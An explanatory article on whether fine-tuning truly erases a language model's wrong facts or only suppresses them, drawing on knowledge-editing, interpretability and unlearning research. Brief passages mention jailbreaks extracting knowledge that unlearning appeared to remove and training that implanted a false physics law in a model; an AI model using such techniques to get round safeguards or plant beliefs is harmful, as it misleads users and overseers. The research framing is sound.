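# Does fine-tuning overwrite a language model's wrong facts or only redirect its answers?

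## What is the difference between overwriting a fact and redirecting an answer?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. During pretraining on web pages, books and other documents, it learns many associations about people, places and things. Some of these are wrong, and others have gone out of date. Developers usually correct them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples that contain the right answer. This changes the model's weights, the numbers set during pretraining. If the model then gives the right answer, fine-tuning has corrected its output, but the old association may still be there. It may remain unchanged in the weights while a stronger signal overrides it, or it may still influence answers that only seem corrected.

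Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o), for subject, relation and object. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) prompt a language model with "The Space Needle is located in the city of", and it answers "Seattle". Here s is the Space Needle, r is the relation of being located in a city, and o is Seattle. A correction changes only the object, turning (s, r, o) into (s, r, o*). The original answer, o, is the one the model gave before the correction, and the corrected answer, o*, is the one it is trained to give instead.

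In this notation, either o or o* can be the true answer. Meng and colleagues edited a model to place the Space Needle in Paris, a claim they chose because pretraining would not have contained it. Much of the evidence from knowledge editing (methods that compute a targeted weight change for one fact or a batch of facts) likewise comes from replacing a true o with a false o*. A developer who corrects a model wants to do the reverse, and a stray error may be easier to change than a truth that pretraining repeated many times, so editing results apply to ordinary correction only with some care. The example used here is therefore an imaginary model that puts the Space Needle in Portland, and a fine-tuning set that teaches Seattle.

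### How a transformer recalls a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is a hidden state. Each layer *l* adds two contributions to it:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

The term a(l) comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, normally earlier ones. m(l) comes from a feed-forward block, also called an MLP, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the hidden state at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)).

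Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J recall facts. Early feed-forward layers first add many attributes of the subject to the hidden state at its last token, including ones the prompt doesn't ask for. For "Iron Man", the tokens that scored highest at that position included Marvel, Ultron, Tony and Stark. Information about the relation then moves to the last position of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers extract the matching attribute from the subject's hidden state and move it to the last position, where the output matrix converts it into a token prediction. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the predicted answer fell by up to 60%. They observed the extraction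 step in about 70% of predictions, so this account does not cover the rest.

Meng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by adding noise to the subject's tokens, which usually made the model lose the right answer. They then restored one clean hidden state at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. Across 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, they found an important site in the middle layers at the subject's last token. Restoring feed-forward contributions there recovered up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention.

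This layout varies between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments on several families and confirmed the role of early feed-forward layers in GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the earliest attention layers contributed more. The feed-forward layers that a correction targets may therefore play different roles in different families.

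On this account, a model produces an answer in a series of steps, and a correction can act at any of them. Fine-tuning might change the information that the early layers produce about the Space Needle, or it might leave that information intact and add something at a later step that gives a different answer a higher score.

The softmax makes these two cases easy to confuse. Suppose the only possible answers are Portland and Seattle, with logits of 5 and 3. Portland then has a probability of 88% and Seattle 12%. If fine-tuning raises Seattle's logit to 8 and leaves Portland's at 5, Seattle rises to 95% and Portland drops to 5%, even though the computation that produces Portland's logit hasn't changed. A large drop in the old answer's probability is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the old association.

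### Three senses of "overwritten"

People use "overwrite" for changes to a model's stored weights, to its computation on a given prompt, and to its visible answer. A correction can succeed at one of these levels and fail at another.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives a strict definition of removing a fact from the weights. Its example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. A procedure has removed the fact if the resulting weights would not be predictably different had the answer been the other year. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, meaning that the weights θ, after the removal procedure U, share no information with the answer Y. Deeb and Roger study unlearning, which deletes knowledge without replacing it, but the definition fits a correction well enough. Once the model has learned to answer Seattle,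 its weights should hold no trace of whether it used to answer Portland or Tacoma. Nobody can compute this shared information directly for a large model, so a working definition has to depend on whether the original answer can be recovered. Overwriting means changing the model so that no one can recover the original answer from it better than chance. Redirection means making the model give the corrected answer while the original association stays stored and recoverable.

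*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), a popular fine-tuning method, freezes the pretrained weight matrix W₀ instead of overwriting it. It trains only an adapter, which is a small addition to W₀ formed by the product BA of two thin matrices. Developers can merge the adapter into the old weights for deployment or keep it separate. If they keep it separate, removing it restores the old model exactly, including its answer of Portland.

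Getting Portland back by removing the adapter doesn't show whether the model still stores it when the adapter is in place. A developer who ran full fine-tuning, which retrains all the weights, could get Portland back just as easily from a saved copy of the old model, and no one would treat that copy as evidence about the new model. The more interesting question is whether Portland can still be recovered from the combined weights, W₀ + BA.

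Redirection would happen during the computation on a given prompt. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) describe an edit that replaces radium with krypton as the answer to "Marie Curie discovered". On their account, the edited layer writes an amplified signal into the hidden state, later layers attend to it disproportionately, and radium does not reach the output. To test this, they trained a single on/off mask that removes a small share of the edited layer's weights, usually under a tenth. The mask put the original answer back ahead of the edited one for 68% to 82% of edits not used in its training, depending on the model and the editing method. The two methods, ROME and MEMIT, change one layer or a few adjacent ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can change weights across the whole network. The result establishes that an edit can suppress a fact without erasing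 it, but not that fine-tuning works that way.

The answer a model gives also depends on how the question is worded. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained a small model on statements of the form "The capital of X is Y", using fictional countries. The model then completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5% of the time, but never completed "- Capital of X:" correctly. These facts were new, so the model had no old answers to return. When fine-tuning corrects a fact, the model has already learned a wrong answer, and it may still say Portland if the wording doesn't bring up Seattle.

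The result of a recall test can depend on when the model is tested as well as how the question is worded. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, fine-tuned a model on facts about new people. Its recall of older facts collapsed, then partly returned, although training never showed the older facts again. The weights must have held those facts through the collapse, so a single accuracy measurement cannot show whether a fact is hidden or erased. Unlike a correction, though, this fine-tuning did not teach conflicting answers about the people in the older facts.

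### Four outcomes of a correction

After fine-tuning, someone gives the imaginary model the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". Four things may have happened:

| Outcome | Answer | What has become of Portland |
|---|---|---|
| Overwritten | Seattle | No one can recover it beyond chance |
| Redirected | Seattle | The model still holds it, and some other prompt or intervention can bring it out |
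| Not learned | Portland, perhaps in a fluent new sentence | It is still the answer |
| Newly invented | Vancouver | Unknown without further tests |

The overwritten and the redirected model give the same answer, which is why a simple accuracy score cannot choose between them.

When a model answers with only a city name, it is easy to see that it has not learned a correction. The error is harder to catch in a full sentence, because fine-tuning also teaches style. The model may now write "Visitors to downtown Portland can ride to the top of the Space Needle for a view of the city", in the same confident style as its new training data. A reviewer who grades fluency, or skims a few hundred such sentences, may well miss the error.

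Models do sometimes give invented answers. In one example from *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), a model originally answered Paris, answered Philadelphia after an edit, and answered London after further fine-tuning. When an edit disappeared, the model often gave a more frequent word of a similar kind instead of its original answer. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) also reports that the original answer seldom returned and that the model usually produced a related term in a fluent sentence. Both papers study what later training does to an edit, not what a correction does to a belief from pretraining, so they show that invented answers occur but not how often they occur in ordinary correction.

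A third answer, such as Vancouver, doesn't prove that the earlier one, Portland, is gone from the weights either. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers wrote facts into a model in twenty successive rounds. The model then got some of these facts wrong, but its log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to possible answers) still carried a detectable trace of the original fact.

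The difference between overwriting and redirection shows up later for people who rely on the correction. If the fact was only redirected, the model may answer "Portland" again under an unusual prompt or after the next round of training. The correction may also fail to carry over to related questions. For example, when a user asks which airport is closest to the Space Needle, the model may recommend the one in Portland. Holmov and colleagues argue that suppression is why ROME and MEMIT edits fail to spread to related facts.

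The difference also matters to whoever checks and approves a correction. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. A checker who ran only one of those tests would have misjudged what the training had done.

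### Measurements inside the model

Four measurements go beyond the visible answer.

The logit lens applies the output matrix to a hidden state from an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last, and lists the tokens that score highest. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write it as LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm[h]·W, where h is the hidden state, LayerNorm rescales it, and W is the output matrix. If Portland led in the corrected model's middle layers and Seattle overtook it near the end, that would suggest redirection.

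Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another and records how the output changes. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which copying a state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into a prompt about the Colosseum changes the answer from Rome to Paris. The copied state therefore carried enough information to decide the city.

A truth probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to separate true statements from false ones, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" with right and wrong countries filled in. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found in *The Geometry of Truth* that a linear boundary often separates the two in larger models. After a correction, researchers can check whether the probe classifies "The Space Needle is in Portland" as true or false.

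The relearning test retrains the model on some of the removed facts and checks whether those left out of the retraining also come back. Deeb and Roger choose facts that can't be guessed from one another, so any left-out fact that returns must still have been in the weights.

Patching can also show where recall fails. Jang and colleagues gave their model prompts in a form it had always failed on, and replaced the hidden state just before the answer with the one from the wording used in training. Accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%. The model had learned the facts but could not recall them when the wording was unfamiliar.

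The lens, the probe and patching all work on hidden states, so they give evidence about the model's computation only on the prompts someone chose to run. Only the relearning test targets the weights. Deeb and Roger point to models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs hidden states on harmful prompts. Probes on those models do poorly, as they would if the knowledge were gone, but jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) still extract it.

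## What does a training step do to the old association?

Whether anyone can recover the old answer, Portland, after a correction depends on what each training step did to the weights. A real transformer is too complicated to work through on paper, so researchers often study a simpler memory, a single matrix that maps a subject to an answer. The matrix leaves out most of what a language model does, but researchers can work out exactly what happens to its old answer when they train it on a new one.

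### A memory made of one matrix

In this simple memory, each subject has a vector k, its key, and each possible answer y has a vector u(y). In a transformer, the key corresponds roughly to the hidden state at the subject's last token, and u(y) to the part of the output matrix that scores the answer y. A matrix W stores a fact as the outer product u(y)kᵀ, a matrix whose rows are all multiples of k. To look up a fact, the model multiplies W by the subject's key and compares the result with every answer vector, which gives each answer a logit:

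z(y) = u(y)ᵀWk

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) treats a transformer's weight matrices this way. Random vectors with many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, so one matrix can hold the sum of many outer products. The outer products for other subjects add almost nothing to the result when the model looks up this one.

Such a memory can hold only a limited number of facts. In *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026), accuracy fell abruptly from perfect once p log p passed a certain multiple of d², where p is the number of facts and d the number of dimensions. Below that limit, a new fact doesn't have to replace an old one. W can also store more than one answer for the same subject. If it contains u(Portland)kᵀ and a larger multiple of u(Seattle)kᵀ for the same key, a lookup returns Seattle.

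### What one step adds

Fine-tuning on "The Space Needle is in Seattle" lowers the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p(o*), which is large when the model gives the corrected answer a low probability. The slope of this loss with respect to each logit is the current probability minus the target:

∂L/∂z(y) = p(y) − t(y)

The target t(y) is 1 for the corrected answer and 0 for every other answer. Because z(y) = u(y)ᵀWk, the chain rule turns this into a slope for the whole matrix, Σ (p(y) − t(y)) u(y)kᵀ. Gradient descent takes a small step against the slope, with a size set by the learning rate η:

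ΔW = η (u(o*) − ū) kᵀ, where ū = Σ p(y)u(y)

The vector ū is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) derives the step in this form, and Bietti and colleagues had earlier obtained an equivalent result. The change has rank one, meaning it is a single outer product, like those that originally stored the facts.

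Now suppose that all the vectors have length 1 and that the answer vectors are at right angles. For the prompt used in training, the step changes the two logits that matter here as follows:

Δz(o*) = η(1 − p(o*))

Δz(o) = −η p(o)

Portland enters the update only through ū, where it is weighted by its current probability. The loss treats Portland like any other wrong answer, and training pushes it down only to the extent that the model still predicts it. This push weakens as the model learns to predict Seattle instead.

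Bietti and colleagues also show that many such steps add up to a multiple of the starting matrix plus a weighted sum of new outer products. The starting matrix matters little when a network starts from random weights, but in fine-tuning it is the pretrained matrix, which contains the Portland association. To remove that association, the new terms would have to cancel it exactly. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, would weaken it, but only along with everything else in the matrix.

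### A worked example

The numbers below are invented for illustration. Portland starts with a logit of 6, Seattle with 1, and each of 100 unrelated cities with 0. Each city's logit then changes at a rate equal to the city's target probability minus its current probability.

| | Start | Seattle draws level | Seattle at 99% | Seattle at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland's logit | 6 | 4.16 | 2.88 | 2.57 |
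| Seattle's logit | 1 | 4.16 | 9.32 | 11.57 |
| Each unrelated city's logit | 0 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Portland's probability | 80% | 28% | 0.16% | 0.012% |
| Portland relative to one unrelated city | 403 times as likely | 65 times | 19 times | 14 times |

When Seattle reaches 99% probability, Portland is still nearly twenty times as likely as any unrelated city. Almost three quarters of the change in the gap between the two answers came from raising Seattle, and the rest from lowering Portland. At that point, the downward push on Portland is about 500 times weaker than at the start. At a constant learning rate, raising Seattle from 99% to 99.9% takes more than eight times as long as reaching 99% did.

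Two quantities stay fixed throughout training, which makes the table easy to check. The logits always add up to 7, because the targets and the probabilities both add up to 1. For every wrong answer, exp(−z) grows at the same rate, 1/Σexp(z), so the difference between exp(−z) for Portland and for an unrelated city stays at exp(−6) − 1, or about −0.998. Portland's logit therefore gets closer to those of the unrelated cities but never reaches them, however long training lasts. If the original answer had been Tacoma, Tacoma would have the higher logit instead, so by Deeb and Roger's definition this correction never removes Portland.

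The example lets every logit move freely, with no shared weights. In a real network, one weight affects many facts, and training the early layers also changes the keys. The theory in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) similarly freezes the features from pretraining and trains only the final linear readout. The paper distinguishes fast suppression of behaviour from slower drift in the model's representations. Because its keys are frozen, the worked example can show only suppression, so a real correction might erase more than the table suggests.

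It might also erase less, because Portland and Seattle are not unrelated answers. Both are cities in the Pacific Northwest, and their vectors probably point in somewhat similar directions. If c is the cosine of the angle between them, and the other answers stay at right angles to both, the change in Portland's logit becomes

Δz(o) = η[c(1 − p(o*)) − p(o)]

The first term is positive because raising Seattle's logit also raises the logits of similar answers. In the 99% column of the table, Portland has about 16% of the probability not assigned to Seattle. If c were above 0.16, the next step would raise Portland's logit instead of lowering it.

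Something like this happens in real models. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters on chat replies, and tracked the probabilities of other replies to the same prompts. Rephrasings of the trained reply became more likely at first and less likely later, while ungrammatical replies became less likely throughout. Ren attributes the early rise to the rephrasings' similarity to the trained reply, and the later fall to the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. The trained replies were not corrections of facts. Also, the probability of every other reply must fall as the trained one nears certainty, so the later fall doesn't show that the other replies' logits fell.

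A developer could instead penalise the answer "Portland" directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, includes such a penalty. But Ren reports that DPO can lower the model's confidence in both replies at once, and that a badly placed penalty can move probability to answers nobody intended.

### How an update reaches other prompts and other facts

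The update contains the key k, so its effect on any other prompt depends on how closely that prompt's key resembles k. For a prompt with key k′, the change in an answer's logit is

Δz(y) = η u(y)ᵀ(u(o*) − ū) × (kᵀk′)

The last factor is the overlap between the keys. If it is zero, the prompt's answer doesn't change at all.

This applies first to the corrected fact itself, because a key is a hidden state and can change with the wording of the question. Suppose a new wording starts with the same logits as in the worked example. Once Seattle has reached 99% on the trained wording, each logit on the new wording has moved by the same amount multiplied by the overlap between the two keys. Seattle then leads only if the overlap is above about 0.44. At 0.4, Portland still leads by 40% to 26%. A single correction can therefore look complete under one wording and fail under another, even if no separate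 mechanism hides the old answer.

The formula also predicts damage to facts about other subjects. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model the countries of invented places. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts of both kinds. Training on a million facts with place-like names lowered accuracy on real facts left out of training by 39 percentage points, while training on the identifiers lowered it by at most 4 points at any scale.

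The damage also grew in step with the overlap. Kaplan and colleagues made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each place-like name with random ones, and measured how similar each kind was to real cities in the model before fine-tuning. They then taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind:

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities (cosine) | Drop in accuracy on other facts |
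|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Place-like name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

These results are hard to explain by a lack of storage capacity, since a million identifiers would take up capacity too. They also count against the idea that fine-tuning makes a model more willing to guess, because both kinds of name gave it the same practice in answering. Place-like names did about the same damage whether the model learned to pair them with real countries, invented countries or random labels.

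According to the rough theory behind the experiment, the risk that a stored fact fails rises as m/(η√(S/d)) gets smaller, where m is how far its answer leads the runner-up and S is the sum of its squared overlaps with all the new subjects. The derivation holds the keys fixed and assumes that every new fact has a different answer, although the experiments reused country names. Kaplan and colleagues therefore use the formula to predict which facts suffer more, not by how much.

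Kaplan and colleagues also found a remedy in a separate experiment with real facts. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on facts outside the training set by about 15 points. A penalty for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the model reduced that drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts, which it had not known before. In a correction, the earlier copy gives the wrong answer, Portland, a high probability, so the same penalty would work against the correction unless the developer excluded that fact from the penalty. Kaplan and colleagues did not test this case.

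### Forgetting that partly reverses itself

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a model on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new people. Recall of the old biographies collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new people. The researchers concluded that the new facts had corrupted the stored associations, because the attention patterns hardly changed and a small network without attention behaved in much the same way. They described much of the old knowledge as erased.

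Palit, Zucchet and colleagues have since shown that much of this forgetting is a temporary loss of access. They pretrained an eight-layer transformer on 4,000 invented people with attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They split the possible values of each attribute into two halves, giving the 2,000 people in group A values from one half and the 2,000 in group B values from the other. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose values all came from B's half. Recall of the facts about group A fell from perfect to 12%, partly recovered, and then declined slowly, while group B was mostly spared. When the new people's values came from both halves, recall for both groups declined slowly, without a sharp drop.

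Even at the lowest point, the model ranked the right answer first among the values in A's half for 86% of A's facts. When it got one of these facts wrong, it had ranked a value from B's half above the right answer.

Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a small associative memory whose keys all share a component:

k(i) = √α μ + √(1−α) e(i)

Here μ is common to all the facts, e(i) belongs to fact i alone, and α sets how much the keys share. In the biographies, the shared part comes from asking about every person's birthplace in much the same way. Early in fine-tuning, all the new facts require the same change, which is to favor answers from B's half. Because every key contains μ, that change moves the hidden states of all facts, old and new, in the same direction. This common shift enters each hidden state with weight α. The part specific to one new fact enters that fact's own state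 with a weight of only 1/n, where n is the number of new facts, so the model learns it much more slowly.

Normalization is what later withdraws the shift. A normalization layer rescales each hidden state to a fixed length, so a large common shift leaves less room for the part that identifies the individual fact. At first this lowers the loss, because the individual parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, their individual parts point to the right answers and the shift gets in the way. In the small model, the shift s grows or shrinks according to the sign of

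σ × g(shared) − s × g(own)

where σ is the size of the individual part, and the two g terms measure how far the shared direction and the individual parts favor the right answers over the model's current predictions. Early on, g(own) is negative and the shift grows. When g(own) turns positive, the shift shrinks and the old facts return. Without normalization, the term with g(own) disappears, and in the small model the collapse was then permanent.

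The slow decline has a different cause. Each new fact also shifts each old one slightly, by an amount that depends on how their individual keys overlap. These shifts differ from fact to fact and nothing reverses them, so they accumulate as long as the new facts still produce errors, and they permanently erode the old facts. In the small model, when an old fact in group A went wrong, the model gave the answer to the new fact with the closest key twice as often as the answer to a randomly chosen new fact.

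An intervention on the transformer supports this division. Palit and colleagues removed the common shift by subtracting the average change from the old facts' logits, which kept the individual changes. The collapse disappeared, and only the slow decline remained.

Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained language model, OLMo 2 1B, either on invented people with randomly assigned attributes or on real products whose manufacturers it did not know, and tracked its recall of 422 older facts. With the invented people, recall collapsed, partly recovered and then gradually declined. With the real products, it fell and never recovered. They suggest that the kind of product hints at the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift keeps helping with the new facts and is never reversed during training. The two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and this was the only pretrained model in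 the study.

To see how many of the old facts had survived, they took the total change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix and removed its top singular direction, the single outer product that accounts for the largest part of the change. They left the rest alone:

| New facts | Training step | Old facts recalled, before and after removal | New facts recalled, before and after removal |
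|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% → 77% | 3% → 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% → 70% | 90% → 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% → 88% | 46% → 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% → 79% | 100% → 66% |

At step 80 of the run on real products, the removal raised recall of the old facts from 73% to 88%, close to its level before fine-tuning, but cut recall of the new facts from 46% to 25%. Removing a random outer product of the same size had no effect on the old facts. The removal also did more than return the model to an earlier point in training. When each model recalled 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the unedited model only 73%.

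None of these old facts was the target of a correction, so their recovery is not direct evidence about a fact that is. The Space Needle's key overlaps completely with itself, and every training step on that fact makes Seattle more likely, until the model gives that answer with near certainty. Removing the top direction might bring Portland back, or it might only weaken Seattle enough for the model to answer with some third city.

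## Which existing beliefs resist correction most?

In the worked example, Portland started with a probability of 80% and Seattle with about 0.5%. Models hold some wrong beliefs more firmly than that and others less firmly, and one would expect the firmest to be the hardest to correct. Researchers have tested this idea since 2024, with results that seem to conflict. One reason is that they have measured the firmness of a belief in three different ways:

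| Measure | What researchers record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | How likely the model is to give the original or the corrected answer before training | Portland 80%, Seattle 0.5% |
| Popularity | How often people look up the subject, or how many other facts involve the subject or the answer | Views of the Space Needle's Wikipedia page |
| Supporting knowledge | What else the model has learned that fits the original answer | Whether it also places the Space Needle beside Portland's river |

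A fact's popularity can be a poor guide to how well a model recalls it. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (Ma, Ju and colleagues, 2024) compared the two and found rank correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 for most kinds of relation. A model may therefore have higher confidence in a fact about an obscure village than in one about a famous building.

### Asking the same thing ten times

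The quickest way to measure answer probability is to give the model one prompt and read off the probabilities of Portland and Seattle, but rewording the prompt may change them considerably.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, instead questioned the model repeatedly, so that they could remove from a fine-tuning set every claim that the base model, which has had only pretraining, could not already recall. A second model wrote five questions about each claim, and the base model answered each question twice. The second model then judged whether each answer supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. A claim counted as known if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one. Of 39,853 factual claims in a set of chat replies, 8,199 (about 21%) did not count as known for Qwen3-4B.

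One of those claims was that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model put the figure at 27% in all ten answers. As Becker and colleagues point out, 27% is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy, so the model was correctly answering a related question. In one reply it also put ordinary matter at 5%, which implies that dark matter makes up 27/(27 + 5), or about 84%, of all matter. To correct this belief, a developer would have to teach the model that dark matter is 85% of matter without changing its answer that dark matter is 27% of total mass and energy.

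Ten identical answers indicate a strong preference but not certainty. A model that answers "27%" three times out of four would still give only that answer in about one of every 18 sets of ten independent answers. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely answers even likelier. With only two possible answers, this squares the odds, so an answer that would otherwise come up 63% of the time comes up about 75% of the time.

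The known/unknown label is too coarse for planning a correction. For 1,575 of the 8,199 unknown claims, none of the model's answers contradicted the claim, so the model may have had no rival answer for training to displace. Badly aimed questions also caused errors. The model gave the right year, 1596, for Warsaw becoming the capital of Poland-Lithuania in nine answers out of ten, but the claim failed because three answers named the wrong city. Reading the ten answers to see whether the model keeps giving the same wrong one is more useful than relying on the label.

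Becker and colleagues deleted the dark-matter claim from their training data and did not try to teach it. Their method can find firmly held wrong beliefs, but they did not test whether such beliefs are harder to correct.

### How likely was the new answer?

The first direct test of answer probability came from Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*. They called a new fact perplexing if the model gave it a low probability before the edit, and they measured the result of the edit on the same scale:

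perplexingness = −log P(o* | s, r) before the edit

ineffectiveness = −log P(o* | s, r) after the edit

They made 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a collection that replaces true answers with false ones, in each of three older models. Besides ROME and MEMIT, they used LoRA and fine-tuning of a single layer. The correlations between the two quantities were all positive:

| Model | Fine-tuning | LoRA | ROME | MEMIT |
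|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| GPT-J | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

New answers that started out less likely therefore tended to end up less likely. Most of these effects are modest. A correlation of 0.48 accounts for 23% of the variation in the outcome, and one of 0.16 for less than 3%. The correlations for fine-tuning and LoRA were much higher, between 0.45 and 0.89, on a second set of 198 facts of the form "A cat is a kind of animal".

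A high correlation here doesn't necessarily mean strong resistance. The correlation would be exactly 1 if training had changed nothing, but it would also be 1 if training had raised every log-probability by the same amount, in which case no fact would have resisted more than any other. The figures show how much of the starting order remained after the edit. Measuring resistance would require comparing how many training steps each fact needed to reach the same probability.

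Ge and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the original answer's probability and the edit's success, though they give no figures. This fits the loss function, which treats the original answer like any other wrong one. For the Space Needle, whether Seattle is already a plausible alternative may matter more than how far Portland leads. True answers are often plausible alternatives, unlike the falsehoods in CounterFact, because they probably appear somewhere in the pretraining text.

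### Popular subjects and reworded questions

Ma and colleagues measured popularity in three ways: monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, the number of links the subject has in the public database Wikidata, and the number of two-step paths there between the subject and the answer. They edited CounterFact facts with ROME and MEMIT, sorted them by popularity, and tested each edit on the original prompt and on rewordings of it.

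On the original prompt, success stayed high and declined only gently as popularity rose. On reworded prompts it dropped much further. The table gives the approximate gap, in percentage points, between the most popular facts and the average:

| Measure of popularity | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia views | 14 | 11 |
| Wikidata links | 21 | 13 |
| Paths between subject and answer | 9 | 7 |

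So the edits changed answers about popular facts when the prompt used the edit's wording, but the old answers persisted with other wordings. This may be because these facts appeared in many wordings in the pretraining data, and an edit made with one wording affects only some of those wordings. Ma and colleagues did not make this comparison for ordinary fine-tuning, where the gap might be smaller because the training set can include many wordings.

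They also showed that the standard tests include few facts that models firmly believe. Subjects in editing benchmarks typically had between 100 and 1,000 page views a month, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 in ordinary question-answering sets. Even with worked examples in the prompt, Llama-2-7B-chat recalled only 57% of CounterFact's original answers before any edit. In about one in six cases, the model gave the original answer no higher probability than the false replacement. High success rates on CounterFact therefore come partly from facts where the model had little to unlearn.

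### Other knowledge that fits the original answer

The imaginary model might also place the Space Needle beside the Willamette River and recommend Portland's airport to the tower's visitors. If someone corrected the city, these associations would still point to Portland. Ma and colleagues' path count comes close to measuring this kind of support, and it had the weakest effect of their three measures. But it counts links in a database, which the model may not have learned.

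Another approach is to compare general facts, on which many others depend, with specific ones. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) makes this comparison for MEND, an editing method that trains a small network to turn gradients into weight changes. The paper covers hierarchies of facts in biology, economics, physics and history, from the general facts at the root to the specific ones at the leaves. Leaf facts were the easiest to edit in 16 of 17 comparisons. In biology, with the smallest training set, accuracy was 42% for leaves, 33% for the middle and 35% for roots. With the largest set, it was 41%, 19% and 20%.

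In 16 of the 17 comparisons, facts in the middle were harder to edit than the roots, even though the roots have the most dependent facts. Leaves do seem reliably easier to edit with this method, but something other than the amount of support must also affect resistance.

Ge and colleagues made a similar comparison with pairs such as "A British Shorthair is a kind of cat", changed to "dog", and the more abstract "A cat is a kind of animal", changed to "plant". Before editing, the models assigned lower probability to the new answers for the abstract facts. MEMIT did worse on abstract facts in both GPT-2 models, and ROME did worse in one of them. Fine-tuning and LoRA did no worse on them in any model. Their p-values were between 0.77 and 0.99. If the tests were one-sided, as the description suggests, values this high mean abstract facts were if anything slightly easier.

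To study where a model's knowledge is stored, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) also divided GPT-2's parameters into two halves in *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*. One half gave the true answers in the cat-and-animal set a higher probability than the other did. When they fine-tuned each half with the other set to zero, the half that gave the true answers a higher probability learned the false ones less well. However, the complete model gave the true answers the highest probability and also learned the false ones best, so more knowledge didn't always mean more resistance.

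There is little evidence that supporting knowledge protects a belief from ordinary fine-tuning. Such knowledge may matter more when a new claim, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, contradicts basic knowledge of the world.

### Popular facts and accidental damage

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* that popular facts are easier to disturb than rare ones, which appears to contradict the earlier work. They built FACTPROP, a graph of 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities. A language model proposed the facts, and the researchers kept only those they could verify in Wikidata. They also left out relations with several valid answers, such as a person's children, so that a changed answer would normally be wrong.

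They measured a fact's popularity by counting the facts in the graph that share its answer, so a fact about an obscure American town is popular if its answer is "United States". Ma and colleagues mostly measured the popularity of the subject, which would make the same fact rare. The count is also only loosely related to public attention. On logarithmic scales, its correlation was 0.41 with word frequency in Wikipedia and 0.26 with page views.

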